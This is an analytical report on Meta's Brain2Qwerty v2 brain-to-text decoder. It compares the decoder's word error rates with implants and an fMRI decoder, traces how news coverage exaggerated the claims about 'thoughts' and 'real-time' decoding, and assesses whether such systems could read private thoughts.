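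The study is almost certainly the one that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2023. Their volunteers listened to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow, rather than typing. Such a system cannot decode individual words precisely because each brain image reflects all the words the person heard over several seconds, as d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues explain in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025). Tang and colleagues instead used the images to guide a language model towards text with a similar meaning to what the person heard.

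An example from Disabled World shows how badly WER suits that goal. A volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the fMRI decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". Only the last word matches, with six words substituted and three added, so the WER is 9/7, or 129%. That is worse than the 86% for v2's sentence about the stairs, even though the fMRI decoder's output kept most of the meaning and v2's kept none.

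Comparing 61% with 8% is therefore a poor way to measure progress, because the two systems had different tasks, used different scanners and were designed to produce different outputs. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), warns against this kind of comparison because reconstructing meaning and transcribing exact words require different tests, even when both produce text. In Meta's defence, few non-invasive systems had produced whole sentences, so there was no good published figure for the same task. But Meta's own paper includes a fairer comparison, in which the new language stages lowered the WER from 43% to 39% on the same recordings.

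### How it compares with implants

Implants are the more useful comparison, because a patient choosing a system would care most about how well each one works. The closest match is a typing implant for people with paralysis, which Jude and colleagues presented in March 2026.

One of the two participants had ALS and the other had a spinal cord injury. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the participant with the spinal cord injury reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with a WER of 1.6%. That is about one wrong word in 60, compared with an average of about 23 in 60 for v2. The participant with ALS typed more slowly. Both used the device where they lived, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

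Speech implants have improved just as much. In 2021, an implant that decoded attempted speech had a median WER of 25.6% with a vocabulary of only 50 words, Jayalath and Parker Jones note. By 2024, the best WER was 2.5%, according to Mantegna and colleagues, who put human transcribers' error rate at around 5 to 10% on standard speech recognition tests.

| System | Users | Word error rate | Speed |
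|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, 2021 | one paralysed person | 25.6% (50-word vocabulary) | not compared here |
| Later speech implant from Edward Chang's group | paralysed | 25% | 78 words a minute |
| Speech implant, 2024 | paralysed | 2.5% | not compared here |
| Typing implant, 2026 | the faster of two paralysed people | 1.6% | 22 words a minute |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, average | nine healthy people | 39% | no live output |
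| Brain2Qwerty v2, best participant | one healthy person | 22% | no live output |

Meta's claim that v2 approaches accuracy "previously exclusive" to surgery is therefore true only of older implants. V2's error rate for its best participant was 22%, slightly better than the two speech implants with error rates around 25%. But its average error rate across participants was 39%, much worse than either implant's, and the best current implants make less than a tenth as many errors as v2 did for its best participant.

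The typing implant also passes its output through a language model, according to Brown University, so relying on one is not a weakness unique to v2. But electrodes inside the motor cortex record a much clearer signal than sensors outside the head, so the implant's language model has less to correct and is less likely to produce a fluent but wrong sentence.

Implants have serious drawbacks besides the surgery. Scientific American reports that the typing implant needs calibrating before each use, which one of its developers compared to tuning a musical instrument every day. But calibration took as few as 30 sentences, whereas v2 volunteers typed an average of more than 2,000 each. A non-invasive system could be worth having even with a higher error rate, since it would spare patients an operation. Madishetty judges that text with a WER of about 18.5% is useful to someone willing to correct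 it but not reliable enough to use unchecked. v2 comes close to that error rate for its best participant, but not on average for the others.

Even this comparison may make v2 look better than it is, because its volunteers could move their fingers and feel the keys. Mantegna and colleagues, who work on decoding speech instead, see "no clear path" for typing-based decoding to help patients who cannot move their fingers. Two such patients have now typed with an implant, so that is too pessimistic about typing in general. But it is a fair criticism of Brain2Qwerty, whose error rate for a paralysed person is unknown and would probably be higher than 39%.

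## How did news outlets describe it, and where did they depart from the paper?

Of nine early news reports on Brain2Qwerty v2, five had "thought" or "thoughts" in the headline. Almost all of them explained further down that the volunteers were typing. Meta used neither word in its announcement, although it had written about "thoughts" when it presented v1 in 2025. Outlets repeated Meta's claims that v2 works in real time and is nearly as accurate as an implant. Reporters also made their own mistakes, some of which made the system look worse than it is.

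### Headlines and articles

The technology site Digital Trends covered the announcement on the same day, in Mirchandani's *Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 turns thoughts into text* (2026). Gizmodo published Wright's article a day later, and The Next Web published its own a day after that. The search-engine summary of the Digital Trends article replaces the headline's "thoughts" with the more accurate "brain activity". Other outlets that used "thoughts" include the Indian news magazine Open Magazine, in *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery*, and the computer hardware site Tom's Hardware, in *Meta releases version two of its brain-computer interface*.

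The table compares the articles from the eight outlets other than Digital Trends.

| Report | Headline wording | Mentions that volunteers typed? | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright (Gizmodo) | "Getting Better at Reading Your Thoughts" | yes | research at an early stage |
| Open Magazine | "Converts Thoughts Into Text" | yes | accuracy still behind surgery |
| Road to VR | "a Step Closer to Telepathy" | yes | errors, size of scanner, magnetic shielding |
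| Tom's Hardware | "turn thoughts into keypresses" | no | too inaccurate for clinical tests, size of scanner |
| InfoQ | "Achieves 61% Accuracy" | yes | accuracy still behind surgery |
| *Text Without Typing* (The Batch) | "Text Without Typing" | yes | accuracy still behind surgery |
| The Next Web | "reads typed sentences from the brain" | yes | scanner, no live output, intended users cannot type, accuracy behind surgery |
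| The Decoder | "closing the gap with surgical implants" | yes | no live output, healthy volunteers only, large differences between people, accuracy behind surgery |

The Next Web and The Decoder give by far the fullest accounts of what v2 cannot do, and neither describes it as decoding thoughts. Headlines are a poor guide to the articles, though. Road to VR has the most extravagant headline of the eight, but also one of the better explanations of why nobody will have an MEG scanner at home soon. InfoQ has a sober headline but writes in its first sentence that v2 decodes sentences "from thoughts".

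### "Thoughts" instead of typed sentences

The volunteers typed each sentence moments after hearing it, and v2 relied mainly on the brain activity that controls finger movements. Someone who reads only that a machine turns thoughts into text will probably picture a person sitting still and thinking. The articles usually correct that picture, but many people see only the headline, on social media or in search results.

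The volunteers pressed the keys of a real keyboard, but the Tom's Hardware article never mentions that anyone typed. It describes the scanner as matching brain activity to "keypresses on a virtual keyboard", so a reader could easily conclude that the volunteers chose letters by thinking about them.

The headline *Text Without Typing* avoids the word "thoughts" but is arguably more misleading, since every sentence v2 decoded was one that somebody typed. The article opens with an imagined device that "reads your intentions" in place of a keyboard, and only later describes volunteers typing for 90 hours. The same newsletter had covered v1 under the headline *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*. Again the text was much better than the headline, and its first paragraph explained that the system guessed what people were typing while they typed it. Editors often write the headlines for other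 people's articles, which may explain some of these mismatches.

### Misread numbers

In the Gizmodo article, Wright treats two separate results as one, writing that a word accuracy of 78% means that "more than half of the sentences" had no more than one wrong word. Both figures describe v2's best participant, but word accuracy pools the errors from all sentences, so it can't show how many sentences had at most one error.

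Word accuracy doesn't determine how many sentences have few errors. If every sentence had nine words, v2 would have a word accuracy of 78% whether it got two words wrong in every sentence or got half the sentences perfect and four words wrong in each of the others. The mistake is understandable, because Meta's post joins the two results with an ambiguous "where", reporting "a 78% word accuracy, where more than half of all sentences" have at most one error.

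Reports also disagree about how much Meta improved the system in the year between v1 and v2. Tom's Hardware puts v1's average word accuracy at 40%, which would make v2's 61% an improvement of 21 percentage points. *Text Without Typing* implies an improvement of only four points, because it attributes to v1 a 43% word error rate that seems to belong to v2's encoder combined with the older language model.

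InfoQ quotes a post by Tory Green, co-founder of io.net, who attributes the progress "almost entirely" to ten times more training data. The extra data clearly helped, but v2 also has a new encoder, and Green's post gives no evidence that separates their effects.

Open Magazine, InfoQ and Road to VR all repeat the comparison in Meta's post between v2 and "other non-invasive methods", which it puts at 8% word accuracy. The Next Web writes that earlier non-invasive systems "managed only single digits" and, in the next sentence, that v1 "topped out around 48 per cent". These statements contradict each other, because v1 was also non-invasive. The contradiction goes back to Meta's comparison, which left out the company's own v1.

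Wright also describes v2 as the first successful use of a large language model to turn noisy brain activity into intelligible sentences. The Next Web attributes a similar claim to Meta, but the claim appears in neither Meta's post nor the paper's abstract. It is also doubtful, because the Texas fMRI decoder of 2023 already used a language model, though a small one by today's standards, to produce sentences from brain scans.

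### Mixing up v1 and v2

Some outlets described v2 with details from the v1 study. The Next Web lists the need for exact keypress times as a current limit and says Meta calls the path to decoding without them "uncertain". But v2 already finds letters without those times, so the article understates what the researchers achieved.

InfoQ reports that v2 works with EEG or MEG, but v2 uses only MEG. The character error rates InfoQ cites, 65% for EEG and 29% for MEG, are from v1. Including EEG makes v2 seem closer to everyday use, because EEG equipment is cheaper and far more portable than an MEG scanner. InfoQ also says the participants read the sentences, as they did for v1, but v2's volunteers heard them.

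Road to VR exaggerates the progress from v1 to v2. It says v1 could decode only individual characters, but v1 often reconstructed whole sentences.

The two systems share a name, and Meta released the training code for both at once, which probably caused much of this confusion. Meta's post on v2 also gives few technical details, so a reporter looking for more could easily have found them in the journal paper on v1. Some reporters also relied on each other's coverage. The Next Web credits Gizmodo for the location of the study and The Register, a British technology site, for a figure on the accuracy of implants.

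The Next Web's warning that fully locked-in patients are unlikely to benefit comes from the v1 research, but it applies equally to v2, which was also trained on data from healthy people pressing keys. Despite its errors, the article would give a patient's family a more realistic idea of the system than Open Magazine's, which makes few factual mistakes but hardly mentions any obstacles.

### Where the exaggeration began

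Several of the strongest claims changed a little at each step from the paper's abstract to Meta's post and then to the news.

| Subject | Abstract by Zhang and colleagues | Meta's post | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | "real-time" recordings | "real-time sentence decoding" | "real-time decoding" (Road to VR) |
| Accuracy compared with implants | "starts to operate at a level" once thought exclusive to them | "approaching levels" once exclusive to surgery | the same claim, attributed to Meta (Open Magazine) |
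| Best participant's sentences with at most one error | "half" | "more than half" | "more than half", given as the meaning of word accuracy (Wright) |
| What v2 decodes | "the production of natural sentences" | sentences from "non-invasive brain recordings" | "thoughts" (five of nine headlines) |

The change in the first row matters most. Meta moved "real-time" from the recording to the decoding, which made a true but unremarkable statement false, or at best very generous, because v2 produces text only after the typing has finished. Reporters can hardly be blamed for repeating Meta's claim, although The Decoder and The Next Web both noticed the problem.

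The comparison with surgery began in Zhang and colleagues' abstract, and Meta's version is, if anything, slightly more cautious. The comparison holds only for older implants, but a reporter who checked Meta's post against the abstract would have found the same claim in both.

Meta used the word "thoughts" in *Using AI to decode language from the brain* (2025), the post that introduced v1, but did not claim that its decoder read thoughts. The post presented two studies. One was of the decoder, which recovered "up to 80%" of the characters people typed. The other was a companion study of how the brain prepares words before typing them, and Meta described it as finding the moment when "thoughts are turned into words". That is a loose description of a study in which people typed memorised text.

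News outlets soon combined the two descriptions. TweakTown ran *Meta's breakthrough* under a headline claiming that AI "can successfully read 80% of thoughts", which joins the percentage from one study to the word "thoughts" from the other. The article first applies the 80% to typed sentences and later, correctly, to characters. *Meta's AI can now read your mind with 80% accuracy* (2025), from the Iraqi News Agency (INA), combined the two studies in a similar way.

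Only v1's best participants exceeded 80% character accuracy. The average was 68% in the preprint and 71% in the journal version. Tom's Hardware's *Meta develops 'hat' for typing text by thinking* left out the "up to" and reported that the system identified the right key about 80% of the time.

A system that gets 80% of characters right will get far fewer than 80% of sentences right. If errors fell at random, a 30-character sentence would be fully correct only about once in 800 attempts (0.8^30). Real errors cluster, so the true share would be higher, but still far below 80%. For its best participant, v2 got 78% of words right but only 28% of sentences.

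Some of the loose coverage of v1 still reported its limits. TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts into words typed on a screen* joked about them in the rest of its headline, "if you don't mind lugging a machine the size of a room around". The article also mentions that the machine weighs half a ton and costs $2 million, and that small head movements disrupt the signal.

Later reports on the v1 journal paper show that plain wording was possible. Dolan's November 2026 article for PsyPost used "typed sentences" in the headline, and its opening paragraph explains that healthy volunteers had memorised the sentences and gives the average error rate. 张 (2026), in *脑机接口技术借AI实现脑活动转文字*, a short report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the system as decoding the brain activity people produce while using a keyboard. Both writers were covering a peer-reviewed paper weeks or months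 after it came out, which may have helped, but The Next Web's headline was equally plain two days after the announcement.

### What research on press releases has found

Meta's post served the same purpose as a university press release, and researchers have studied how exaggeration passes from press releases into the news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the research paper did.

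They looked for stronger advice to readers, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Year of press releases | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when the press release did not |
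|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Conclusions about humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Conclusions about humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The pattern is strong for causal claims and conclusions about humans, and it held up well the second time, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition was at fault, because it counted any advice missing from the paper as exaggeration, even a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate.

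These studies show a correlation, which doesn't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration. A press officer and a journalist might independently simplify a finding in the same way. Copying is still the more likely explanation for most of the exaggeration, because journalists routinely work from press releases and exaggerated far less often when the release was accurate.

The coverage of v2 only partly fits this pattern. Journalists took "real-time decoding" from Meta's post, much as the studies would predict, but "thoughts" wasn't in the post. Six of the nine reports on v2 have "thoughts" in the headline or first two sentences, where Sumner and colleagues looked for a story's main causal claim. That is far more than the 9 to 18% of stories that added a causal claim or a conclusion about humans to an accurate press release. Nine articles are too few to give a reliable rate, and they are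 not a random sample, but the difference suggests that journalists already had a habit of describing brain–computer interfaces this way.

Because the method treats the research paper as the standard, it would not count the comparison with surgical implants as exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that papers may exaggerate, and that their own figures are therefore probably too low.

They also found that caveats were rare in press releases, and that news stories tended to include them when the press release did. Meta's two posts illustrate this on a small scale. The obstacles Meta named in 2025 were imperfect accuracy, the need to keep still in a shielded room, and the lack of tests on patients. TweakTown mentioned all of them, despite its headline. In 2026, the only obstacle Meta mentioned was that the system is still less accurate than surgical methods. It also described the volunteers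 as "wearing" an MEG device, which suggests something portable, although the machine fills a room. Open Magazine, whose article follows the post closely, mentioned no other obstacle either.

The British studies found little evidence that caveats reduce a press release's news coverage or that bold claims increase it. In the 2011 sample, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to news stories, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the later sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues discuss found that exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The studies counted news stories rather than clicks, so they don't show whether a headline about thoughts brings an outlet more readers.

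*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that causal overstatements in press releases became less common after the 2014 study. A company announcing its own research may have less reason to change than a university does.

### Is "thoughts" an acceptable shorthand?

The best argument for the word "thought" is that it describes the purpose of the research. Meta wants to help people who can't move, and a system that worked for them would have to use something other than finger movements. Wright looks forward to patients who can "communicate via thought", which is a reasonable description of that goal. Most readers also don't know what magnetoencephalography is, but they can at least learn from "turns thoughts into text" that the signal comes from the brain.

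The word "thoughts" is also common in reports on implants, where it is easier to defend. Scientific American's headline about the typing implant described paralysed people as typing "using their thoughts". They were attempting finger movements that their bodies could no longer carry out, so the word conveyed the important fact that they were not typing with their fingers. The same word is misleading in coverage of Meta's experiment because the participants did type with their fingers.

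The Next Web's plain wording, "reads typed sentences from the brain", is short and clear, and it leaves out nothing essential. It also prepares readers for the main medical problem, which is that the system learns from typing, something its intended users can't do. A patient's family that reads only about "thoughts" has no reason to suspect this and may hope for help that doesn't yet exist.

*Several inaccurate or erroneous conceptions and misleading propaganda about brain-computer interfaces* objects more broadly to talk of "mind reading", arguing that it leads people to believe a device can access any thought they have. In practice, such systems recognise a user's intention only when the user performs a task that the designers chose in advance. The authors worry that the phrase will make people fear for their privacy and turn them against the field, and they partly blame researchers and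 developers who use it themselves.

On balance, the shorthand "thoughts" does more harm than good in a headline about v2, though it does much less harm when the article promptly explains that people were typing. Readers may be less sensitive to wording than the objection to this shorthand assumes. Bratton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did not consistently distinguish between statements such as "might increase", "is linked to" and "is associated with". But those phrases differ only in how strongly they suggest a cause, while "thoughts" and "typed sentences" describe different activities, so readers probably picture different things.

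### How much did the reports discuss privacy?

None of the eight articles in the first table mentions privacy. Wright compares v2 to mind-reading but doesn't ask what Meta, which makes its money from advertising, might do with people's thoughts. A journalist who really believed Meta could read thoughts would naturally ask that. That none did suggests the writers didn't take their own headlines literally, though their readers had no way of knowing that.

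When Meta presented v1, a column reposted by QOSHE, *Meta's brain-to-text tech is here. We are not remotely ready* (2025), carried a photograph of Meta's chief executive with the caption "Mark Zuckerberg, mindreader?". The column described the research and the brain implants of Elon Musk's company Neuralink as part of a wider push by technology billionaires to connect brains to machines.

Privacy is a common subject in articles about the ethics of such devices. In *Media Representation of the Ethical Issues Pertaining to Brain–Computer Interface (BCI) Technology*, Beck, Liberman and Dubljević (2024) examined 182 English-language articles from 2013 to mid-2024. Privacy was the most common concern, raised in 47% of them, followed by safety at 44%. Only 8% discussed the harm of promising patients too much. The tone was critical in 41% of the articles and enthusiastic in 8%. About two-thirds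 of the articles from the first half of 2024 were critical.

Those figures don't describe ordinary technology news, because Beck and colleagues excluded technical articles that mentioned ethics only in passing. Most reports on v2 don't mention ethics at all, so they would have been excluded too. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, a paper on decoding speech from the brain, describes recent media coverage of new technologies as mixing "unbridled technical optimism with dystopian pessimism". With Brain2Qwerty, the optimism and the pessimism mostly appeared in different articles, so someone who read only the launch news would have come across the idea of a company reading thoughts without any discussion of whether it could read private ones.

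## Could such a system read thoughts a person does not mean to express?

Brain2Qwerty v2 can't read such thoughts, because it decodes only sentences that someone is typing. Other systems have recovered words that people said silently in their heads and scenes that people pictured with their eyes closed, though nearly always after researchers had told them what to say or picture. Nobody has yet turned a person's free, private thinking into intelligible sentences.

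### What "mind-reading" means

In philosophy and psychology, "mind-reading" usually means working out what other people believe, want or feel from how they behave, which everyone does. Writers on the ethics of brain technology use the word for inferring what is in someone's mind from measurements of their brain. *The Autonomous Mind*, a paper on the right to freedom of thought, calls this "brain-reading". Its examples include working out from brain activity whether a person is looking at a face or a house, what they are hearing, and which objects they dreamt of. It also warns against overstating how well neuroscience can decode thoughts.

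By that broad definition, v2 does read brains. But people who worry about mind-reading usually mean a machine that can read thoughts they have chosen to keep to themselves. Whether a decoder could do that depends largely on which of four things it decodes.

| What the system decodes | Example | How researchers know the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A movement someone is making | typing on a keyboard | the keyboard records it |
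| A movement someone attempts | a paralysed person trying to type | they ask for a particular sentence |
| Inner speech | saying a sentence silently | they ask for a particular sentence, or the person reports it afterwards |
| Thoughts never put into words | picturing a remembered scene | they show the scene beforehand |

Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes movements that people are making. The keyboard log had already recorded what the volunteers typed, far more accurately than v2 did, so the decoded text reveals nothing they had kept private.

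Implants for paralysed people mostly decode attempted movements. An onlooker may see nothing happen, but the user is deliberately trying to communicate. In their survey, Yang and colleagues distinguish attempted speech from inner speech, which a person imagines without trying to speak. In the motor cortex, however, the difference is partly one of degree.

### Inner speech

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. ALS or a stroke had left three of them with speech that strangers could not understand. The fourth had ALS and could move only his eyes.

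The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. For one woman, a simple decoder identified 98% of the words she tried to say aloud and 73% of those she imagined saying, where guessing would give 14%. An imagined word generally produced much the same pattern of activity as an attempted one, but weaker. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech decoded inner speech at better than chance.

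Three participants then said whole sentences silently while a decoder wrote them out in real time. The word error rate was between 14% and 33% with a vocabulary of 50 words. For the two participants who also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it was between 26% and 54%. The participants found inner speech less tiring than trying to speak.

The researchers had supplied all those sentences, and the participants were saying them on purpose. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether an implant could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for, using tasks in which people tend to talk to themselves. In one, a woman memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The signal from electrodes in a speech area carried information about all three arrows. The researchers detected no such information when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she memorised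 a sequence of directions as a line drawing. She was probably repeating the arrows to herself in words, since the signal grew stronger when the researchers asked her to do that. The effect was weaker in a second participant.

In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes in a grid. The researchers restricted the decoder's output to number words, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on.

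Free thought was much harder to decode. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about a favourite film quote, for example, the decoder produced mostly gibberish, though it produced more words than when they asked participants to clear their minds. The researchers chose not to publish the few plausible phrases because they couldn't tell whether these matched what the participants had been thinking.

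An implant in a speech area can therefore reveal some private inner speech, mainly when a person is rehearsing something simple in words. Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to prevent this. In one, they trained a decoder of attempted speech on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. This should be possible even for people who can't move, because all four participants' brain activity differed between trying to speak and only imagining it. The method worked well on stored recordings, but the researchers had not yet tried it live.

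The other safeguard was a mental password, a keyword the user had to say silently before the system would decode their inner speech. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether the keyword was present 98.75% of the time.

Both safeguards protect a user from accidental output, but not from whoever controls the device, since that person could retrain the decoder or turn off the password.

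Inner speech is far harder to detect from outside the head. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Csaky and colleagues recorded one person at length with EEG and MEG. When the person silently read one of five possible words, decoders identified it 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the person said the word in their head, the decoders did essentially no better than guessing.

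*Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues, September 2026) had more success by starting from heard speech. The researchers used recordings of 13 trained musicians listening to and imagining two 27-second poems. They trained a decoder on the listening recordings, then converted each imagined recording into an estimate of how the same person's brain would have responded to hearing the poem. The decoder picked the right word 14% of the time for heard speech and 7% for imagined speech, compared with about 4% for a control decoder trained on mismatched words and recordings.

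These are low scores for an easy version of the problem. All the words came from the two poems, and the researchers told the decoder where each word began and ended. Even current work on heard speech relies on such help. *MEG2text* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the decoder is given each word's start time and has to rank just 50 candidates.

Maghsoudi and colleagues then added GPT-2 and varied its weight relative to the brain signal. For heard speech, ranking the candidate words by the brain signal alone worked better than using the language model alone. For imagined speech, the language model alone worked better, and the best mixture gave it more weight. Relying on the language model may suit a patient, who can reject a wrong guess, but it would be a serious weakness in a system for spying on people, because the less the brain signal contributes, the more the output reflects what people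 in general tend to say.

A decoder would also be hard to train on spontaneous inner monologue, because it learns from recordings with known answers. Marquardt and colleagues point out that nobody can write down what a person was thinking at each moment without already having a machine that reads minds. Researchers can ask the person afterwards, but they won't learn exactly when the thought occurred. They can give the person a word to think, but then the recording also contains the response to the instruction.

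Marquardt and colleagues studied silent reading instead. They recorded one person for about 49 hours with 19 EEG electrodes while showing about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes stories, one word at a time. Their decoder did reliably better than chance and was still improving when they had used all the data.

Their argument rules out training a decoder directly on private thoughts, but one trained on other brain activity might still decode them. Kunz and colleagues' decoder of attempted speech picked up some inner speech without having been trained on any. The researchers would struggle to check what it decoded from private thoughts, as they did with the film quotes.

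### Heard stories and remembered scenes

Some decoders are designed to recover meaning rather than exact words or movements. The best known is the University of Texas fMRI decoder of 2023, which was probably the source of Meta's 8% baseline. Its developers recorded three people listening to 16 hours of stories, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work.

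*Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) outlines the method, which amounts to guessing and checking. A language model helps generate possible word sequences. Another model predicts the brain activity each sequence would cause, and the decoder keeps the sequences whose predictions best match the scan.

UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) reports that the decoder's text closely matched the meaning of the story about half the time. In one story, the narrator didn't know whether to scream, cry or run away, and instead said "Leave me alone!" The decoder's version included the screaming and crying and ended with "I told you to leave me alone".

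Those participants were hearing the words, so the decoder was recovering something that came from outside. In a closer test of private thought, they imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. Choosing among five known stories is much easier than transcribing an unknown thought.

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) moved further from language. Six people each spent about 17 hours on experiments, watching some 2,000 short silent videos and later picturing 72 of them from memory with their eyes closed. Horikawa trained a decoder to turn each fMRI scan into numbers representing the meaning of the video's caption. A program then started from a meaningless placeholder and changed words over 100 rounds, keeping the sentences whose numbers came closest to those decoded from the scan. For a video of someone jumping from a waterfall,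 its guesses began with "spring flow" and ended with "a person jumps over a deep water fall on a mountain ridge", according to Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It*.

When people were watching a video, the description was good enough to pick out that video from 100 about half the time. For remembered videos, accuracy was nearly 40% for the best participants, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy fell only slightly when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas, so the method probably didn't depend on people silently describing the scenes to themselves.

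This is good evidence that a machine can describe a thought that a person has not put into words. But the thought was hardly private, because each trial began with a written description of the video to remember, and participants had practised matching the descriptions to the videos. Horikawa also averaged five scans of each memory for the main results, although single scans still gave understandable descriptions. Accuracy was lower while participants were reading the description and preparing, and for most of them it was closer to chance. This suggests that they had to picture the scene deliberately for the decoding to work.

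The descriptions also rarely mentioned emotions, because the people who wrote the training captions were told to describe what was visible. Horikawa regards the output as an interpretation of brain activity rather than a literal reconstruction of what someone is thinking. The method has not yet been tried on mind-wandering or dreams.

### Does the need for cooperation still protect people?

In 2023, the Texas researchers tested whether their decoder could work on an unwilling person. When they applied one person's decoder to another person's scans, the text was unintelligible. Participants could also prevent their own decoder from reproducing a story as they listened to it, either by naming and imagining animals or by silently telling themselves a different story.

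Since then, Tang and Huth have made it much easier to move a decoder from one person to another. They recorded two people's brain responses to the same stories or films and trained a converter to predict one person's brain activity from the other's. A decoder trained on many hours of one person's brain activity could then work on a new person's.

| Data from the new person | Decoding accuracy, in standard deviations above chance |
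|---|---|
| 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
| 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 |
| 10 hours of stories, with the person's own decoder | 15.3 |

The change reduced training from about 16 hours to about one, according to Airhart (2025) in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, a university article on the later journal paper. The output is less exact but can still be revealing. In one test story, a waitress at an ice cream parlour said she didn't know where she wanted to be, only that it wasn't there. A decoder adapted with silent films produced "I was at a job I thought was boring" (Live Science, *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*).

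The new method also needs cooperation, because people still have to lie in a scanner and watch the films, but they may understand less about what they are agreeing to. Someone could consent to watching cartoons and unknowingly supply everything a language decoder needs. Tang and Huth raise this problem themselves.

Other research may further reduce the need for cooperation. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* presents a way to convert brain activity between people who have not seen the same images. If that worked for language, scans from an unrelated experiment might be enough. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* proposes using silent films to map how the brain represents meaning in children and in people who have trouble understanding language. This could help patients, but it also means the method might work on a person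 who understands little. Maghsoudi and colleagues used MEG to decode imagined speech without any training data from the person being decoded, although that person still had to imagine a known poem on request.

More data from each person still helps a great deal. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people and found that recording each person for longer was more effective than adding people.

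Distraction has held up better as a protection. Airhart reports that it still makes the improved decoder's results unusable. But it can help only people who know that someone is trying to decode their thoughts and can keep up the effort. The original tests were also very small, and NIH describes the participants as members of the laboratory. In the animal-naming test, the 2023 decoder couldn't recover the story from a distracted person's scan, but this doesn't rule out traces of the story that a better decoder could find.

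### What would have to change for Brain2Qwerty to work on an unwilling person?

The biggest obstacle is that the task requires typing, which an unwilling person can stop doing. A system that worked without typing would have to decode imagined typing or inner speech, and nobody has shown that v2 can decode either. Lévy and colleagues suggested imagined typing as a way to help patients, but that also takes deliberate effort.

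A decoder of finger movements may also be a poor starting point for silent speech. Kunz and colleagues dropped the electrodes in one participant's hand area from their analysis because they could not reliably decode the speech tasks from that area. An MEG scanner covers the whole head, so its recordings may also contain signals from speech areas, but a new decoder would have to learn to use them.

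Secrets often involve particular names and places, and these may be the hardest words to decode. Without its language model, v1 got 68% of characters wrong in words that were missing from its training sentences. It did no better than chance on letters that are rare in Spanish, such as K and W. It also put all digits in a single category, so it could not have revealed a PIN. V2 learned from far more varied sentences and may do better with unfamiliar words, but its language model can still replace an unusual name with a more common word.

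All of v2's reported results come from people who had each supplied ten hours of typing as training data. An unwilling person would not do that, so a decoder would have to work with little or no training data from them. The fMRI and MEG researchers are trying to achieve this.

Head movement gives people another way to resist. Conventional MEG sensors stay fixed, so a person could spoil the recording by moving. Wearable sensors called optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) would weaken this protection, because they move with the head. In the five-word experiment, researchers have already decoded silent reading from OPM recordings, and also from EEG and conventional MEG.

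Wearable MEG systems are not yet portable, however. Even the small OPM systems made by the company Cerca still need shielding, according to Road to VR. Movement adds to the problem, because a sensor that turns within even a weak background magnetic field registers a change unrelated to brain activity. For now, a person would have to enter a shielded room and put on the helmet, so secret recording with MEG is very unlikely, though people could still be recorded if others forced them into the room.

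Other methods don't need magnetic shielding. EEG is already portable, though v1 was much less accurate with it. Huth told UT Austin News that the Texas approach should also work, at lower resolution, with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a more portable way of measuring blood flow in the brain. A less accurate portable system might therefore arrive sooner.

### Is it too early to worry?

Some neuroscientists doubt that current systems can do this. *A 'brain decoder' can read minds. But how good is it?* (Ramakrishnan, 2023) quotes Edmund Lalor of the University of Rochester, who was not involved in the Texas study. Lalor considered the study's threat to privacy minimal and said researchers were "very, very far away" from quickly reading anybody's mind without their knowledge. In an article on mind captioning, which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, Huth and Horikawa both defend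 their own systems, saying that they require consent and can't discern private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," Huth said.

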